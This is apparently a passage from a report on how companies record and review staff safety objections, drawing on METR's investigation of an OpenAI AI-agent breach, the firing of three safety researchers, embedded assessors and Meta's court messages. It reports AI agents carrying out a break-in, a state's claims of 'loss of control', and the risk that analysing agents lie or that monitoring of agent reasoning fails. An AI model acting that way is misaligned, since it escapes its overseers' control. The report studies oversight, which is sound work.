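The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out in a draft that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The two sets partly overlapped. When a company selects the evidence, investigators should at least know how it made the selection, as these investigators did.

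They also tested whether the larger collection was complete. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to find the action behind each one in the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A reviewer uses the same method when she takes objections from interviews and looks for them in a register.

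The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made errors that took the investigators some time to notice, and the investigators admit they might not have detected deliberate lies. They checked samples by hand, but this is still a serious weakness. A reviewer of a company's register should probably also use another developer's model and compare the results.

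OpenAI agreed that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the report. The investigators could then add a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions without an explanation in the text. They wrote that it hadn't. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty; the private version contained more than a hundred.

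METR acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their choices while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. But any reviewer who can work only by invitation faces this pressure, even if she refuses payment. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should reduce it, since developers won't be able to decline them.

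For checking a decision record, the investigation's main limitation was its scope. By agreement with OpenAI, it covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and the investigators worked out in detail what hundreds of them had been doing. Greenblatt lists the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own response among the questions the investigation left out. The investigators therefore had no mandate to examine the employees' emails about monitoring or to ask why on-call staff let the test continue in June.

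Soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and before the investigation was finished, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations or at least review them. A reviewer could also compare the incident log with the register to check whether anybody had warned about each incident.

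### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation.

OpenAI first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 9 October its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described in public. They said the decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that the company had never fired anyone for doing so, and that it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They preferred to keep employment matters private and didn't think a public argument would resolve anything. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers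 after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement at length.

The researchers disputed this account. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak said he was told, with no details and nothing in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

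Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he took this to imply he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and that he denied having done so. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that, according to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

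The three sent that letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees and published it on 8 October. They wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time" and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and had told an executive about it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarises these points. The researchers worried that the dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to speak.

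Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the act that broke its rules, but an employer can have good legal and personal reasons for keeping that private. The researchers know what they did, but they have an interest in describing it favourably and may not know everything the investigation found. Their role in the METR investigation makes the dismissals look suspicious, but people who work closely with outside investigators handle a lot of sensitive material and so have more opportunities than most to break a rule about it. The blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the public facts fitted anything from a pretext to an offence that left the company no choice but to dismiss them.

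The two sides may also have had different rules in mind, since OpenAI refers to "clear policies" and the researchers refer to working norms. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI had a strict policy on confidential information but managers had allowed looser contact with METR while everyone was trying to understand the breach. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

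Such a rule should specify who may speak to a reviewer, what they may share without asking, and who can quickly answer their questions. Staff should also log what they hand over, which would protect the company as much as the employee. A log might have settled much of this dispute by showing whether Korbak gave METR anything he shouldn't have.

Employees should be able to take a safety objection to the reviewer without asking their managers first. If the company wants to dismiss somebody who has an open objection or works with a reviewer, it should write down the reason and show it to a board member who had no part in the decision. The company could still dismiss the person, but the board would have a chance to notice a pretext.

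An objection in the register should also stay open if the person who raised it is dismissed. If Korbak's warning about monitoring was entered in such a register, it should remain open, and either someone else should argue for it or he should have a way to reply from outside the company. Nobody has reported whether OpenAI recorded the warning.

Fear would also inflate the reviewer's coverage figure. In the invented company, she heard about 60 objections, of which 45 were in the register. If frightened staff had kept quiet about 12 of the 15 unregistered ones, she would have heard about only 48, and coverage would have been 94% instead of 75%. She should therefore be suspicious of a very high figure if many people have refused to speak to her.

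### Embedded assessors with limited access

On 12 September Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The three researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to back out. It did not back out, and on 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

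Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. ITPro reports that Apollo will also see flagged behaviour and "intervention records". The intervention records may come closest to a decision record, because they could show what people did after a warning.

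The programme gives assessors less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, though they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports these criticisms and OpenAI's reply that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

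Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. That seems fair. The access may well be enough for the technical questions the assessors are investigating, since they can examine how a model behaves without reading everybody's messages. OpenAI also has good reasons to limit who sees its secrets.

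The same terms would be inadequate for checking a decision record. A reviewer looking for unregistered objections needs to choose whom she interviews and to read the messages in which employees complain to each other. The approved list also deters the employees she most needs to hear from. A worried engineer who contacts Apollo can't have a serious conversation until OpenAI knows about it. An exception for safety objections would fix this while keeping the controls on technical secrets.

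### Names, redactions and legal advice

In a small team, a code such as T-14 gives a tester little anonymity, because colleagues may recognise her from her experiment or her writing style. The register could show most staff a paraphrase and keep the original for the ombudsman and the reviewer. The reviewer should be able to speak to T-14 privately. Otherwise the reviewer can't find out whether the company reported the objection accurately or invented an easy one that it could answer well.

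The company can keep entries secret by putting each entry's fingerprint in the hash chain instead of its full text. An outside reviewer can then check, without reading the entries, that nobody has changed the chain. When the company later discloses an entry, the reviewer can check that it matches its fingerprint. The company needs to add random text to short entries before fingerprinting them. Otherwise, if an entry were just a name, a colleague could work it out by trying everyone on the team until one name gave the right fingerprint.

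A company that redacts a published review should let the reviewer include a statement like METR's about OpenAI's redactions. Readers still can't check the redacted text, but the statement makes it harder for the company to change the review's meaning unnoticed.

In American law, a company can normally refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers in a lawsuit if they were made for the purpose of legal advice. This attorney–client privilege covers the communications but not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Managers may be tempted to send every safety objection through the legal department, but doing so does not make the facts privileged. For example, privilege would not protect the fact that the agent deleted files in 18 of 400 runs, though it may protect a lawyer's advice on the risk of being sued over it.

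Showing privileged legal advice to an outside reviewer can also end its privilege, so the company should keep the objection, the tests and the decision as ordinary business records and the legal advice in a separate file. The entry can mention that the decision-maker took legal advice without repeating it. If that advice was the real reason for the decision, readers should at least know that it played a part.

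The fear of lawsuits is realistic. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and state Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has tested those claims yet. In a case like this, the state can ask for internal emails, including any warnings sent before the breach.

### Meta's messages in a New Mexico court

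Staff objections can come out in court even if the company didn't record its answers to them. New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal emails and messages from Meta in a lawsuit over the safety of children on the company's platforms. Reuters reported in January 2026 that some of them concerned AI companions, chatbots that people can talk to as friends or romantic partners, and that minors could use these chatbots.

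The messages show that some of Meta's safety staff objected to companions built for romantic and sexual conversations. In March 2024, one employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for controls that would let parents turn off the chatbots, but that the AI team's leaders had resisted and said the decision was Mark Zuckerberg's. The state argued that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, had rejected its safety staff's advice.

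Meta said this was inaccurate, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents to create a false picture. The filing cited no message or memo by Zuckerberg himself, so the public had to rely on what other people wrote about his views. One meeting summary suggested that he wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers but wanted fewer restrictions than his staff had proposed.

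Stone's complaint could be justified. Lawyers for one side choose the messages that help their case, and an employee's remark is weak evidence of why someone else made a decision. But a signed decision from early 2024 would have been a much better answer than a spokesman's statement two years later, and Meta would have wanted the court to see it if Zuckerberg's reasons were good. It could have shown what he decided about parental controls, what he knew about the objections and why he thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

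If its reasons were bad, the signed decision would have strengthened the state's case, and a cautious lawyer will think of that first. But the staff had already put their objections in writing, so the choice was whether a court would see them with an answer or without one. A company might avoid this by forbidding written objections, but its executives would then know less about the product they were releasing. The reviewer would also have to rely entirely on interviews, and such a company probably won't encourage its staff to speak freely to her.
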